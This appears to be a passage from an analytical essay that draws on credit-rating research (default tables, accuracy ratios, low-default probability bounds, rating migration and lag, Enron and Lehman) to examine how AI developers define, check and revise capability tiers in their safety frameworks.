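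Mowshowitz takes developers' thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model crosses a line but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the line or find a way around it. If a model is obviously dangerous but falls short of the line, he expects the developer to act anyway. Anthropic did reword this threshold in July. A two-tier label is lossless only when someone really does decide at the boundary. If decisions depend instead on an unpublished judgment about how near the line a model is and how dangerous it seems, outsiders who see only the tier cannot predict them.

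### A test for choosing the number

No credit study gives a number of tiers that an AI framework should adopt. The calculations above do suggest a procedure, which a designer can carry out separately for each capability:

1. List every decision that will depend on the tier, such as restricting access, moving the model's weights to a more secure system or pausing training. For each, write down the level of capability at which the decision should change.
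2. Merge any decisions that should change at the same level. The number of distinct levels left, plus one, is the provisional number of tiers. A proposed tier that would change no decision should go.
3. Estimate the measurement error by repeating the tests with different questions, prompts and testers. If two boundaries are less than about four standard deviations apart, expect more than one wrong label in five between them, and either improve the test or merge the tiers.
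4. Imagine the most capable model likely to appear before the next revision of the framework. If it would share the top tier with today's best model but need stronger safeguards, split the top tier now.
5. Ask who else will rely on the label. If their cutoffs differ from the developer's, publish the underlying estimate for them, since more tiers would only help by luck.

The position of each boundary should also reflect which mistake is worse. Suppose that leaving safeguards off a model that needs them is nine times as bad as putting them on a model that doesn't. Then a developer should add safeguards once the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 10 percent, which happens when the estimate is 1.28 standard deviations below it. For a threshold of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, that is an estimate of about 1.6. The nine-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and a developer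 would have to defend its own. But with an error of this size, an estimate of 1.97 would normally be enough to act on under any ratio that treats missing safeguards as worse than unnecessary ones.

The procedure gives three tiers for biology in OpenAI's framework, because safeguards become due before release at one level and during development at another. OpenAI would also have to show that its tests can tell those two levels apart. For Anthropic's acceleration threshold, the procedure gives two tiers. Anthropic would set the boundary for action below 2 and publish the estimate beside the label.

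## Defining tiers so that their accuracy can be checked

Even with the right number of tiers, developers can put models in the wrong ones. Credit rating agencies discover similar mistakes by waiting to see which borrowers default. AI developers can't wait for catastrophes, so how they define their tiers determines whether anyone can check them.

### Testing grades against defaults

An agency tests its grades by listing every borrower it rated on January 1 and counting, a year later, how many in each grade defaulted. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the results for companies worldwide from 1981 to 2024:

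| Grade | Average share defaulting within a year | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC to C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

The average default rates are in the right order, and from BB down each grade's rate is at least four times that of the grade above it. Single years are noisier, with the grades in order in 37 of the 44 years if ties count as correct. In 2019, 0.11 percent of BBB companies defaulted and no BB companies did, a kind of reversal that a few chance defaults can cause.

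These figures depend on what counts as a default. Nearly 60 percent of the 145 defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept materially less than it had promised. S&P counts these as defaults, but an agency that counted only missed payments and bankruptcies would have recorded fewer than half as many defaults.

### Correct order and correct level

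The accuracy ratio, which S&P calls the Gini ratio, measures how well grades put borrowers in order. Here is an invented portfolio of 100 borrowers in an ordinary year and in a bad one:

| Grade | Borrowers | Defaults in an ordinary year | Defaults in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 12 |

In the ordinary year 10 borrowers default and 90 survive, which makes 900 pairs of one defaulter and one survivor. The defaulter had the worse grade in 603 pairs and the better grade in 83. In the other 214 the two had the same grade. The accuracy ratio is the difference between the first two counts as a share of all pairs:

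(603 − 83) / 900 = 0.58

Random grades would score about 0, and grades that ranked every borrower that defaulted below every borrower that didn't would score 1. S&P calculates the same score from areas under a curve. Its corporate ratings average 0.83 over one year and 0.69 over seven, because grades are less informative about the distant future.

In the bad year every grade is twice as risky, yet the accuracy ratio rises to 0.65. A lender who had set aside money expecting 2 percent of A borrowers to default would have lost twice as much as expected, which the ratio does not show. Checking a grade's default rate requires a stated rate to compare with the outcome, and agencies do not commit to one. Among B companies, 0.25 percent defaulted in 2007 and 10.87 percent in 2009.

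A correct ranking may be enough for an investor choosing between two bonds, but AI safeguards also depend on where the thresholds are set. A developer that ranked its models perfectly could still set its High threshold so far up the scale that every model below it, with few safeguards, was already dangerous. Testing a capability threshold therefore means checking whether it is set at the right level, which is harder than checking the ranking.

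### One letter, several meanings

Moody's and S&P have both said that their grades mean the same thing for every type of borrower. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund tested this on Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 in *Credit ratings across asset classes* (2017). The journal that published the paper, Review of Finance, summarizes the results for bonds rated A:

| Type of borrower or security | A-rated bonds that defaulted | Accuracy ratio across all grades |
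|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Cities and other municipalities | 0.00% | 0.44 |
| National governments | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Financial firms | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

The ratios use a different formula from S&P's, so they are comparable only with each other. Ratings of structured finance, which includes the mortgage securities whose inflated grades became notorious in 2008, did badly on both order and level. The results also extend beyond the crisis. Moody's ordered municipal bonds slightly better than corporate ones but graded them much more harshly, at least in the researchers' municipal sample. The researchers think the agencies' incentives explain most of the pattern, because the securities that brought in the most revenue got the most generous grades.

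OpenAI uses the word "High" for both biology and cybersecurity, and defines severe harm the same way for both. That is a better start than the credit rating agencies made, but nobody has tested whether a High model is about as dangerous in one field as in the other.

A grade can also change its meaning over time. In *The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt*, Blume, Lim and MacKinlay (1998) asked whether American companies' ratings had been falling because the companies had become riskier or because the agencies had become stricter. Using data from 1978 to 1995, they found that stricter standards explained at least part of the fall.

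Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo extended the test to 2009 in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (2011). They predicted each company's S&P rating from its debts, profits, size and other characteristics, and let the prediction shift by a separate amount for each year. The shifts would have stayed near zero if standards had been constant, but ratings were about one notch lower by 1995, two by 2001 and three by 2006. A company with the finances of a typical AAA borrower in 1985 would have been rated AA-minus in 2009. For a company with average characteristics, the chance of a rating below investment grade rose from 18 to 81 percent.

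*The myth of tightening credit rating standards* disputes this. It compares each company's characteristics with those of the average company in the economy, and finds little evidence that standards became stricter. If agencies care about a borrower's size relative to the economy, a company with the same inflation-adjusted assets in 2009 as in 1985 would deserve a lower grade under an unchanged standard, because other companies had grown. Both earlier studies adjusted volatility for the average of rated companies each year, but they measured size in constant dollars.

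If rating standards became stricter, companies in each grade should default less often. Baghai and colleagues tested this but could draw no conclusion, because the effects of booms and recessions obscured any trend. S&P's later figures are some evidence that standards became stricter. Between 1981–1995 and 2010–2024, the simple average of the yearly default rates fell from 0.24 to 0.03 percent for BBB, from 1.2 to 0.2 percent for BB and from 5.3 to 1.6 percent for B. But this evidence isn't conclusive either, because interest rates were very low for much of the later period and governments supported borrowers during the pandemic.

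Bond prices are also mixed evidence. Among companies with the same actual rating, those that the model rated one notch higher paid 0.095 percentage points less in interest, compared with a difference of 0.74 points for a full notch in the actual rating. Investors therefore offset about an eighth of the apparent strictness, or up to a third in other versions of the test, which suggests they thought some of it was unwarranted, but not most of it.

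Researchers have more than forty years of data on thousands of borrowers and still have not resolved whether a BBB rating means what it once did. If an AI developer changes its standards, later researchers will have far less data to work with, unless the developer records how the old and new standards classify the same models.

Such changes matter because people act on labels. When Moody's recalibrated its scale in 2010, many grades changed even though the borrowers had not. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) found that the new grades still mattered to investors and issuers, for reasons beyond regulation.

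### What zero catastrophes can prove

Some loan portfolios have the same problem as AI tiers. A bank may lend to a few hundred very safe borrowers and see no defaults for years. The best estimate of their default probability from that data alone would be zero, which a prudent bank should not accept.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the highest probability that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record. Suppose there are n independent trials, each with the same probability p of a bad event. The chance that none occurs is

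(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Pick a level α, such as 0.05, and reject every value of p for which the chance of a clean record is below α. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 50 trials and α = 0.05, the bound is 5.8 percent. So if each release of a model is a trial, 50 releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk as high as about one in 17 per release. For small probabilities the bound is roughly 3/n, so bringing it down to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe.

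Pluto and Tasche also use evidence from riskier grades to bound the default probability of safer ones. In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, and none has defaulted. Since A borrowers are supposed to be no riskier than the others, the bank can use all 800 borrowers as evidence about A, which gives an upper bound of 0.37 percent on A's default probability. For grade C, the bank can use only that grade's 300 borrowers, so the bound is higher, at 0.99 percent.

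This method provides almost no information about the top AI tier, which matters most. If a framework has 20 models in its High tier, one in Critical, and no catastrophes so far, the bound is 13 percent for High and 95 percent for Critical. Even the 13 percent is doubtful, because it assumes that Critical models are at least as dangerous as High ones. Critical models are more capable, but they also have stronger safeguards, and the risk of catastrophe depends on both.

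*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) notes complaints that the bound is too conservative, although practitioners seem to use it widely, and develops an alternative that doesn't require choosing α. A Bayesian estimate starts from an assumption about which probabilities are plausible and updates it with the data. If every value of p is equally plausible at the start, 50 clean trials give an average estimate of 1/52, or 1.9 percent. This average is more natural to use in a cost calculation than the bound, but with so few trials it depends heavily on the starting assumption.

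### Why models are not independent trials

Borrowers tend to default together in recessions, so a year without defaults may only reflect a good economy. Pluto and Tasche accounted for this with a common factor that affects all borrowers. At a correlation of 12 percent, the lowest that international bank rules then used for companies, the 95 percent bound for their 300 grade C borrowers rose from 0.99 to 2.78 percent.

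AI models probably have more in common than borrowers do. A new model often inherits data, training methods and safeguards from its predecessor, so a weakness in one may be present in all. If 50 models came from five families whose members were safe or unsafe together, they would count as five independent trials, and the bound would be 45 percent.

Models also share the same attackers. If no competent group tried to build a weapon with AI help in the past three years, every model released in that time has a clean record, whether or not it could have helped. And each generation is more capable than the last, so a clean record for models from 2024 is weak evidence about a model that can do things they could not.

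Some events may also go unreported. A default is hard to hide because the creditor wants to be repaid, but a person who used a chatbot to plan an attack has good reason to conceal it.

### Evidence to use in place of catastrophes

Incidents are the nearest thing AI has to defaults. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is evidence that such attempts happen, but it doesn't show how much the models would have helped, which is what a capability tier is meant to describe.

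A lapse in safeguards tests whether a model can help with harm only if people attempt harm while it lasts. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap that came to light in Anthropic's August risk report, which also downgraded a verdict the company had given in February. If none of these exchanges led to harm, the formula gives an upper bound of about one in 44 million on the rate of harm per exchange. But the users were contractors doing a job, so hardly any of them can have been trying to make a weapon, and nobody knows how many attempts there were.

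Incident counts also rise when a company monitors more closely. Developers could still use them to test whether tiers are in the right order if they shared one definition of an incident, monitored every tier equally closely and reported incidents per million users. No developer does all of this yet.

A human uplift trial measures something closer to what the thresholds describe. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI model or only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group complete a task. OpenAI's High threshold in biology nearly describes such a trial, because it concerns whether a model gives a novice real help compared with the tools available in 2021.

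The trials have to be large. If 20 percent of people succeed without the model and 30 percent with it, researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, so a model that raised the success rate by half could easily appear to make no difference. The tasks must also be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and paid volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker. By the time a trial of laboratory work is finished, the developer may have released another model.

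Forecasts are quicker, but forecasts of catastrophe are nearly impossible to score. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 0.1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would favor the second expert by odds of only 1.1 to 1. It makes more sense to ask forecasters about things that will soon be known, such as the result of an uplift trial or whether the next model will cross a threshold. Forecasters who do well on these questions have earned some trust when they estimate the chance of catastrophe, though their skill may not carry over.

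Of these substitutes, uplift trials seem the best way to check whether a threshold is in the right place, at least for misuse. They help little with thresholds for sabotage or automated research, where the concern is what an AI system does with little human involvement. Incidents are better evidence about safeguards than about tiers.

### How rewording moves a threshold

All of these checks assume that the definition stays the same while evidence accumulates. Anthropic's thresholds for AI research show how hard that is. In early February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

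The new version described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to the speed at which AI capabilities improve or to the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of improvement, and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

The threshold moved considerably for readers who had understood it the other way. Progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers. If, with computing power fixed, the speed of progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, then doubling productivity speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.41, and doubling the speed requires a fourfold gain in productivity. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would be at the threshold if it refers to productivity, but well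 short of it if it refers to the speed of progress.

The threshold for advanced biological and chemical weapons also changed. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely, and the current version covers models that can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need. A model that sped up a state program's routine work but could not replace its experts might have crossed only the old threshold, while a model that replaced a missing expert for a private group might cross only the new one.

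These definitions may well be better. Anthropic also documents its changes more openly than credit rating agencies have, with marked-up copies of each recent version, and its August Risk Report has a section on each of the two revised thresholds. But the marked-up copies don't show whether any model would change tier. Economists had to reconstruct that for credit ratings, using a statistical model and a quarter-century of data. A developer could check directly by classifying the same handful of past models under the old and new wording and publishing both results.

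### Comparing one company's tiers with another's

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The study checked whether commitments were written down, not whether they were good, and it predates the 2026 revisions to the frameworks.

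The remaining differences in wording matter. Google's lower threshold for AI research applies when AI has pushed progress "substantially" above historical rates, while Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the pace. A company progressing at 1.6 times the old pace could reasonably say it had crossed Google's threshold but not Anthropic's. In biology, OpenAI looks at how much a model helps a novice, while Google asks whether the model has the minimum abilities needed for severe harm. Either standard could be stricter, depending on the model.

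So a reader can't assume that two companies' tiers are equivalent, even if their names are similar. The large credit rating agencies rate many of the same companies, and Baghai and colleagues cite research showing that their grades for corporate debt are highly correlated. AI frameworks have no such overlap, because developers classify their own models. An outside tester with access to several companies' models could create that overlap by applying each framework to all of them. Ten models would be enough to reveal a large mismatch, but not a difference as small as the one Baghai and colleagues found.

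### What a checkable definition contains

A definition that someone could test might read like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> The trial for the upper biology tier compares two groups of similar people who have one year of university biology, with at least 300 people in each group. One group uses the model with its refusals removed, and the other has only the tools available in 2021. Both groups attempt the same specified, harmless laboratory task. A model belongs in the tier if people using it complete the task at least 1.5 times as often as people without it. The trial can only estimate this ratio, so the model enters the tier unless the trial rules out a ratio of 1.5 or more with 90 percent confidence.

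This tier definition specifies the users, the task, the comparison and the state of the model, so that two independent testers should reach similar results. It also gives a number and specifies in advance how to handle unclear evidence, by requiring the developer to show that the model belongs in the lower tier.

The developer should publish three other things with its tier definitions. The first is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, for instance that no model placed in the lower tier next year will reach a ratio of 1.5 when outsiders test it. The second is a short list of older models and their tiers, with the models reclassified whenever the developer changes the wording of the definitions. The third is a definition of a reportable incident that is the same for every tier.

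A developer could not run a 600-person trial for every model, but it could run one for a few models of different abilities, see how the results relate to scores on cheaper automated tests, and use those tests for the rest, with a margin for error. It can then check the order of the tiers on a second task that was not used to set them. With ten models in the lower tier and five in the upper, there are 50 pairs containing one model from each tier. The accuracy ratio is the share of pairs in which the upper-tier model helps people more, minus the share in which it helps them less.

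## What rating migrations show about slow-moving grades

Even a well-defined label can mislead people if it is out of date. Credit researchers study rating migration, the movement of borrowers between grades over time, to find out how promptly grades follow changes in risk. They have found that grades tend to move late and in small steps, and that an outsider could have partly predicted the direction.

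### Reading a transition matrix

A transition matrix is a table of the chances of moving from each grade to each other grade in a given period. S&P Global Ratings publishes one for companies every year. The table below gives the one-year averages for 1981 to 2024, as the number of companies out of every 10,000 that began a year in each grade:

| From / to | AAA | AA | A | BBB | BB | B | CCC to C | Default | Not rated |
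|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 8,728 | 892 | 51 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 308 |
| AA | 45 | 8,774 | 750 | 44 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 374 |
| A | 2 | 148 | 8,942 | 464 | 23 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 404 |
| BBB | 0 | 7 | 305 | 8,733 | 321 | 40 | 9 | 14 | 571 |
| BB | 1 | 2 | 10 | 444 | 7,889 | 625 | 50 | 56 | 923 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 447 | 7,518 | 479 | 293 | 1,241 |
| CCC to C | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 40 | 1,318 | 4,507 | 2,612 | 1,503 |

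Each row covers the companies that held a given grade on January 1 and shows their status on December 31. Of the BBB companies, 87.33 percent kept their grade, 3.12 percent moved up, 3.70 percent moved down and 0.14 percent defaulted. S&P stopped rating the remaining 5.71 percent, for instance because they had repaid their debts or merged with another company.

Most companies may be about as safe in December as in January, so the large numbers on the diagonal don't prove that grades are sticky, meaning that they stay the same even when the underlying risk has changed. Letter grades also leave out smaller moves within a grade. Among companies rated exactly BBB, with no plus or minus, 77.67 percent were still on that notch a year later.

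If a company's next grade depended only on its present one, which statisticians call the Markov property, multiplying the table by itself would give accurate rates for longer periods. Projected this way over three years, 2.2 percent of BB companies would default, but S&P counted about 3.2 percent. Part of the difference comes from companies that defaulted after S&P had stopped rating them, which make up 14.8 percent of all defaults in its records. Removing that share leaves about 2.7 percent, still well above the projection. The letter grade BB therefore seems to leave out some information about which companies are likely to default. Some of that information is in the plus or minus, and some may be in how a company reached BB.

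### Yearly cohorts and continuous observation

S&P's table uses the cohort method. If N_i companies start the year in grade i and N_ij of them end it in grade j, the estimated chance of that move is

p_ij = N_ij / N_i

The method ignores whatever happens in between. A company that drops from A to BBB in March and returns to A in October counts as unchanged. If no company goes from A to default within a calendar year, the estimated probability of that move is zero, even if many A companies fell to B and many B companies defaulted.

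Lando and Skødeberg (2002), in *Analyzing rating transitions and rating drift with continuous observations*, argue for using the exact date of every change. For each pair of grades, they divide the number of moves from i to j by the total time that companies spent in grade i, measured in company-years. That gives a yearly rate, q_ij. The rates go into a matrix Q, with each diagonal entry set so that its row adds up to zero, and the chances of every move over a period of t years are then

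P(t) = exp(Qt) = I + Qt + (Qt)²/2 + (Qt)³/6 + …

where I is the identity matrix, meaning that nobody has moved yet.

Take a scale with two grades, A and B, plus default. Companies move from A to B at a rate of 0.10 a year and from B to default at 0.05. Nobody has ever gone straight from A to default, and to keep things simple there are no upgrades:

| Q | To A | To B | To default |
|---|---|---|---|
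| From A | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| From B | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| From default | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the move from A to default over one year, the first two terms of the series are zero. The third adds 0.10 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.0025, the fourth subtracts 0.000125, and the later terms are negligible. The total is 0.0024, so an A company has about a 0.24 percent chance of falling to B and then defaulting within the year. A rough check gives the same answer. About 9.5 percent of A companies fall to B during the year and spend an average of half a year there. At a 5 percent annual rate, that gives them a 2.5 percent chance of default, and 2.5 percent of 9.5 percent is about 0.24 percent.

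Lando and Skødeberg make the same point with 20 imaginary companies, none of which goes from A to default. The cohort method gives A companies no chance of default, and continuous observation gives them about half a percent. On S&P's real data for 1988 to 1998, the two methods gave these one-year default rates:

| Grade | Cohort method | Continuous observation |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.01% |
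| A | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| BBB | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| BB | 0.95% | 0.65% |
| B | 5.00% | 4.40% |
| CCC to C | 20.48% | 37.60% |

The bottom row differs most because many companies fall to CCC during the year and default soon afterward. The cohort method counts those defaults under the grade each company held in January. Continuous observation counts them under CCC, which also explains why most of the other rates are lower.

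Continuous observation makes good use of scarce data, so it should suit AI tiers, where changes will be few. But it normally relies on the Markov property. In the two-grade example, the 0.24 percent assumes that a company just downgraded from A is no more likely to default than one that has been in B for years. If recently downgraded companies defaulted at three times the usual rate, the figure would be about 0.7 percent.

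### Why downgrades follow downgrades

Bonds that recently entered a grade seem to differ from those that have been there longer. *The Implications of Corporate Bond Ratings Drift* (Altman and Kao, 1992) found in two decades of S&P ratings that the next change after a downgrade was usually another downgrade. Researchers call this rating momentum, or rating drift.

Simple counts like these can mislead, as Lando and Skødeberg point out about other work. In the matrix above, an AA company is about 18 times as likely to move down in a year as to move up, because there is only one grade above it and many below. If a company was downgraded into AA, its next rating change would usually be another downgrade even if its history had no influence. A proper test compares two companies in the same grade, one that came from above and one that came from below.

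Lando and Skødeberg ran that test on 6,659 companies that S&P rated between 1981 and 1997. They modeled the rate of downgrades from a grade as

α(t) × exp(βZ)

where Z is 1 if the company's previous change was a downgrade and 0 if it was an upgrade. The factor α(t) can take any value on any date, so it absorbs recessions, which push everyone's grades down together. If history doesn't matter, β is zero. Here are some of the results, converted into ratios:

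| Next step down | Rate after a downgrade, relative to the rate after an upgrade |
|---|---|
| A-plus to A | 1.8 |
| A-minus to BBB-plus | 3.3 |
| BBB to BBB-minus | 3.3 |
| BBB-minus to BB-plus | 3.0 |
| BB to BB-minus | 1.2 (could be chance) |

The BBB-minus figure matters most in practice because BBB-minus is the lowest investment grade. A company just downgraded to BBB-minus is about three times as likely to lose investment grade as one just upgraded to it. Momentum was much weaker for upgrades and appeared in only a few grades. It was also weaker among financial firms, perhaps because a bank that loses its good rating often merges with a stronger one.

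The longer a company had been in a grade, the less likely it was to leave in either direction. For BBB companies, the downgrade rate fell by roughly 40 percent with each further year in the grade. The effect of a previous rating change also fades, and is hard to detect after about 30 months. Lando and Skødeberg suggest that agencies may be reluctant to lower a rating by more than one notch at a time, so a company on its way down passes quickly through the grades in between. *Confidence sets for continuous time rating* builds this into the estimates by letting recently downgraded companies enter a hidden "excited" state, in which further downgrades are more likely.

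Agencies' rating changes mostly continue in the same direction as the previous change. This momentum would be surprising if grades kept up with risk. Suppose that each grade is four small steps wide, that a company is equally likely to move one step up or down the scale each month, and that its grade changes as soon as it crosses a boundary. A company that has just been downgraded is on the top step of its new grade, so it is one step from an upgrade and four steps from another downgrade. The chance that its next grade change reverses the last one is therefore four in five.

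Slow agencies are the obvious explanation for a string of downgrades, but prompt agencies would also produce one when business trouble builds over several years, as it often does. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare grades with some other measure of risk.

### Rating through the cycle

Rating agencies say their grades move slowly because they rate through the cycle, meaning that they try to look past the temporary effects of booms and recessions. *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) summarizes Moody's position that its grades are stable because they measure default risk over long investment horizons and change only when the agency is confident that a change in risk is likely to last. A point-in-time estimate, by contrast, uses everything known today and may be different next month.

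A car maker might have a 0.3 percent chance of defaulting within a year in normal times and a 1.5 percent chance in a recession. A point-in-time estimate rises fivefold when the recession starts and falls back when it ends. A through-the-cycle grade stays where it is, because the agency expected a recession sooner or later. But if the car maker has permanently lost customers to a competitor, the grade should fall at once. In the first bad quarter, the two cases can look much the same. An agency that waits a year to find out will avoid a needless downgrade if the cause is a recession, but its grade will be a year out of date if the customers are gone for good.

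In *An Anatomy of Rating Through the Cycle*, Löffler (2004) models a borrower's condition as having a lasting part and a temporary part, and assumes the agency grades the borrower by how it would fare at a low point. Such grades are stable and can miss changes in near-term risk even when the agency makes no mistakes. Poor short-term prediction may therefore result from what agencies have chosen to measure.

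In practice they look past the cycle only partly. Nickell, Perraudin and Varotto (2000), in *Stability of Rating Transitions*, estimated separate matrices for years of weak, normal and strong economic growth, using Moody's ratings from 1970 to 1997. Borrowers with low grades were much more exposed to downgrades and defaults in weak years. Cousin and Kheliouen likewise find that downgrades of poorly rated companies become more common as the economy weakens, though moves of more than two grades are too rare to link to the cycle. The swings are easy to see in S&P's yearly totals:

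| Year | Companies upgraded | Companies downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 13.56% | 9.35% |
| 2009 | 4.79% | 19.12% |
| 2020 | 2.74% | 18.45% |
| 2021 | 10.14% | 5.43% |
| 2024 | 9.63% | 5.84% |

Recessions do some permanent damage, so even a perfect through-the-cycle scale would show more downgrades in 2009 than in 2007. It is harder to argue that so much permanent damage occurred in 2020 and then stopped by 2021.

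A transition matrix averaged over 44 years therefore doesn't describe any particular year very well. Someone using it in early 2020 would have expected about 11 percent of companies to be downgraded over the next 12 months, but more than 18 percent were.

### Waiting for a large gap, then closing part of it

Altman and Rijken compared agencies' grades with the grades a statistical model would have given the same companies. They found that an agency changes a grade only when the difference between the two grades passes a threshold, and that it then makes only part of the adjustment.

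To state the rule, let g be the gap, in notches, between the published grade and the grade that current data support. Let k be the threshold and f a fraction between 0 and 1.

If g is smaller than k, the grade stays.

If g is k or more, the grade moves by f × g.

In an example with invented values, k is two notches and f is one half. A company rated A loses its largest customer, and its data now support a rating of BBB-minus, four notches lower. Nothing else happens to the company.

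| Review | Grade the data support | Gap before the decision | Published grade after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | A | 0 | A |
| First | BBB-minus | 4 | BBB-plus |
| Second | BBB-minus | 2 | BBB |
| Third | BBB-minus | 1 | BBB |

One piece of bad news has produced two downgrades in a row, so the ratings show momentum even though the company's risk changed only once. The published grade then stays one notch too high indefinitely. The rule also helps agencies avoid reversing their rating changes, as they want to. If the company's data improve by a notch after the third review, its grade is already right.

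In their follow-up paper, *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*, Altman and Rijken (2005) estimate that the full through-the-cycle method increases rating stability by a factor of 3.5. Its two parts, the focus on lasting risk and cautious grade changes, contribute equally. Partial adjustment makes reversals rarer in the short run and creates the drift that earlier researchers noticed.

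These results depend on the model being a fair standard. Analysts talk to a company's managers and may know that a bad quarter was a one-off, in which case the agency is right to leave a gap between its rating and the model's. But private knowledge doesn't easily explain why agencies close only part of that gap when they change a rating, and then often change it again in the same direction.

Löffler (2002), published in 2005 as *Avoiding the Rating Bounce*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Agencies say they change a grade only when they are unlikely to have to change it back soon. Löffler expressed that policy as a formal rule and found that the rule alone produces grades that change rarely, move repeatedly in the same direction and lag behind risk, which matches the evidence.

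Such a rule can make an agency wait until a company is well past the boundary of its grade. Suppose the company's risk wanders with no trend, with a standard deviation of s notches over a year. If it is now g notches past the boundary, the chance that it crosses back at some point within the year is 2Φ(−g/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep that chance to 10 percent, g must be at least 1.645s. If s is 1.5 notches, the agency would have to wait until the company was about two and a half notches past the boundary.

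Löffler also found that a rating agency can lose more information by avoiding rating reversals than by checking a borrower's credit quality only twice a year. By analogy, this suggests that a fixed schedule of frequent tests won't keep an AI developer's capability tier current if the people who decide are unwilling to change it until they are sure.

### Prices that move before grades

A credit default swap is a form of insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. When traders worry more about a borrower, its spread rises the same day, so spreads are a continuous measure to compare with grades.

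In *The Relationship Between Credit Default Swap Spreads, Bond Yields, and Credit Rating Announcements*, Hull, Predescu and White (2004) compared swap prices from 1998 to 2002 with announcements by Moody's. Spreads tended to rise before downgrades, negative outlooks and reviews for downgrade (Moody's version of watch status). The reviews still gave traders significant new information when announced, but the downgrades did not, because the market had already taken account of the news, partly from Moody's own warning.

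The spreads were far from a perfect guide to downgrades. The quarter of cases in which spreads had risen most accounted for about 43 percent of downgrades, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The rest came without an unusually large rise, and many large rises were not followed by a downgrade. An agency that simply followed the swap market would have acted earlier on average but been wrong more often.

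Several American surveys show that most investors consider credit rating agencies too slow, according to Altman and Rijken (2006) in *A Point-in-Time Perspective on Through-the-Cycle Ratings*.

### Enron, Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank

Enron, an American energy trading company, is the usual example of lag. Its shares were worth more than $80 at the start of 2001. In October it announced a large loss and a billion-dollar reduction in shareholders' equity, and by November 27 the shares had fallen to about $4. Moody's and S&P had lowered its grade in steps that autumn, but both kept it at the lowest notch of investment grade until November 28. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later.

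The agencies had some excuses. Enron had hidden debts from them, and they were waiting for a rival, Dynegy, to complete a rescue merger. A downgrade might have wrecked the merger, in part because some of Enron's debts would fall due if it lost investment grade. But fraud can't explain the last few weeks, when the accounts were publicly in doubt and the share price had collapsed. The downgrades, each too small, look very much like partial adjustment.

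The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed from a higher grade. On the morning of September 15, 2008, when it filed for bankruptcy, S&P rated it A and Moody's gave it the equivalent grade, four notches above the bottom of investment grade. Each agency had lowered it by a single notch that summer and put it on watch in its final week. The swap market was much more alarmed. On the last trading day before the filing, insuring Lehman's debt cost about 7 percent of the insured amount per year. If h is the yearly rate of default and lenders expect to recover a share R of what they are owed, the spread is roughly

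spread = h × (1 − R)

With R at 40 percent, h is 0.07 / 0.6, or 0.117, which means about an 11 percent chance of default within a year. Historically, 0.05 percent of companies rated A have defaulted within a year. The 11 percent figure probably overstates the real chance, since sellers of insurance also charge for bearing risk in a panic, but no plausible correction would bring it near 0.05 percent.

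A few weeks later, insurance against a default by Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, cost even more, yet Morgan Stanley survived with help from the government and a Japanese bank. Anyone who studies only the banks that failed will wrongly conclude that market prices always predicted the outcome. Lehman might also have survived if the government had rescued it, so the rating agencies' error was partly a misjudgment of politics.

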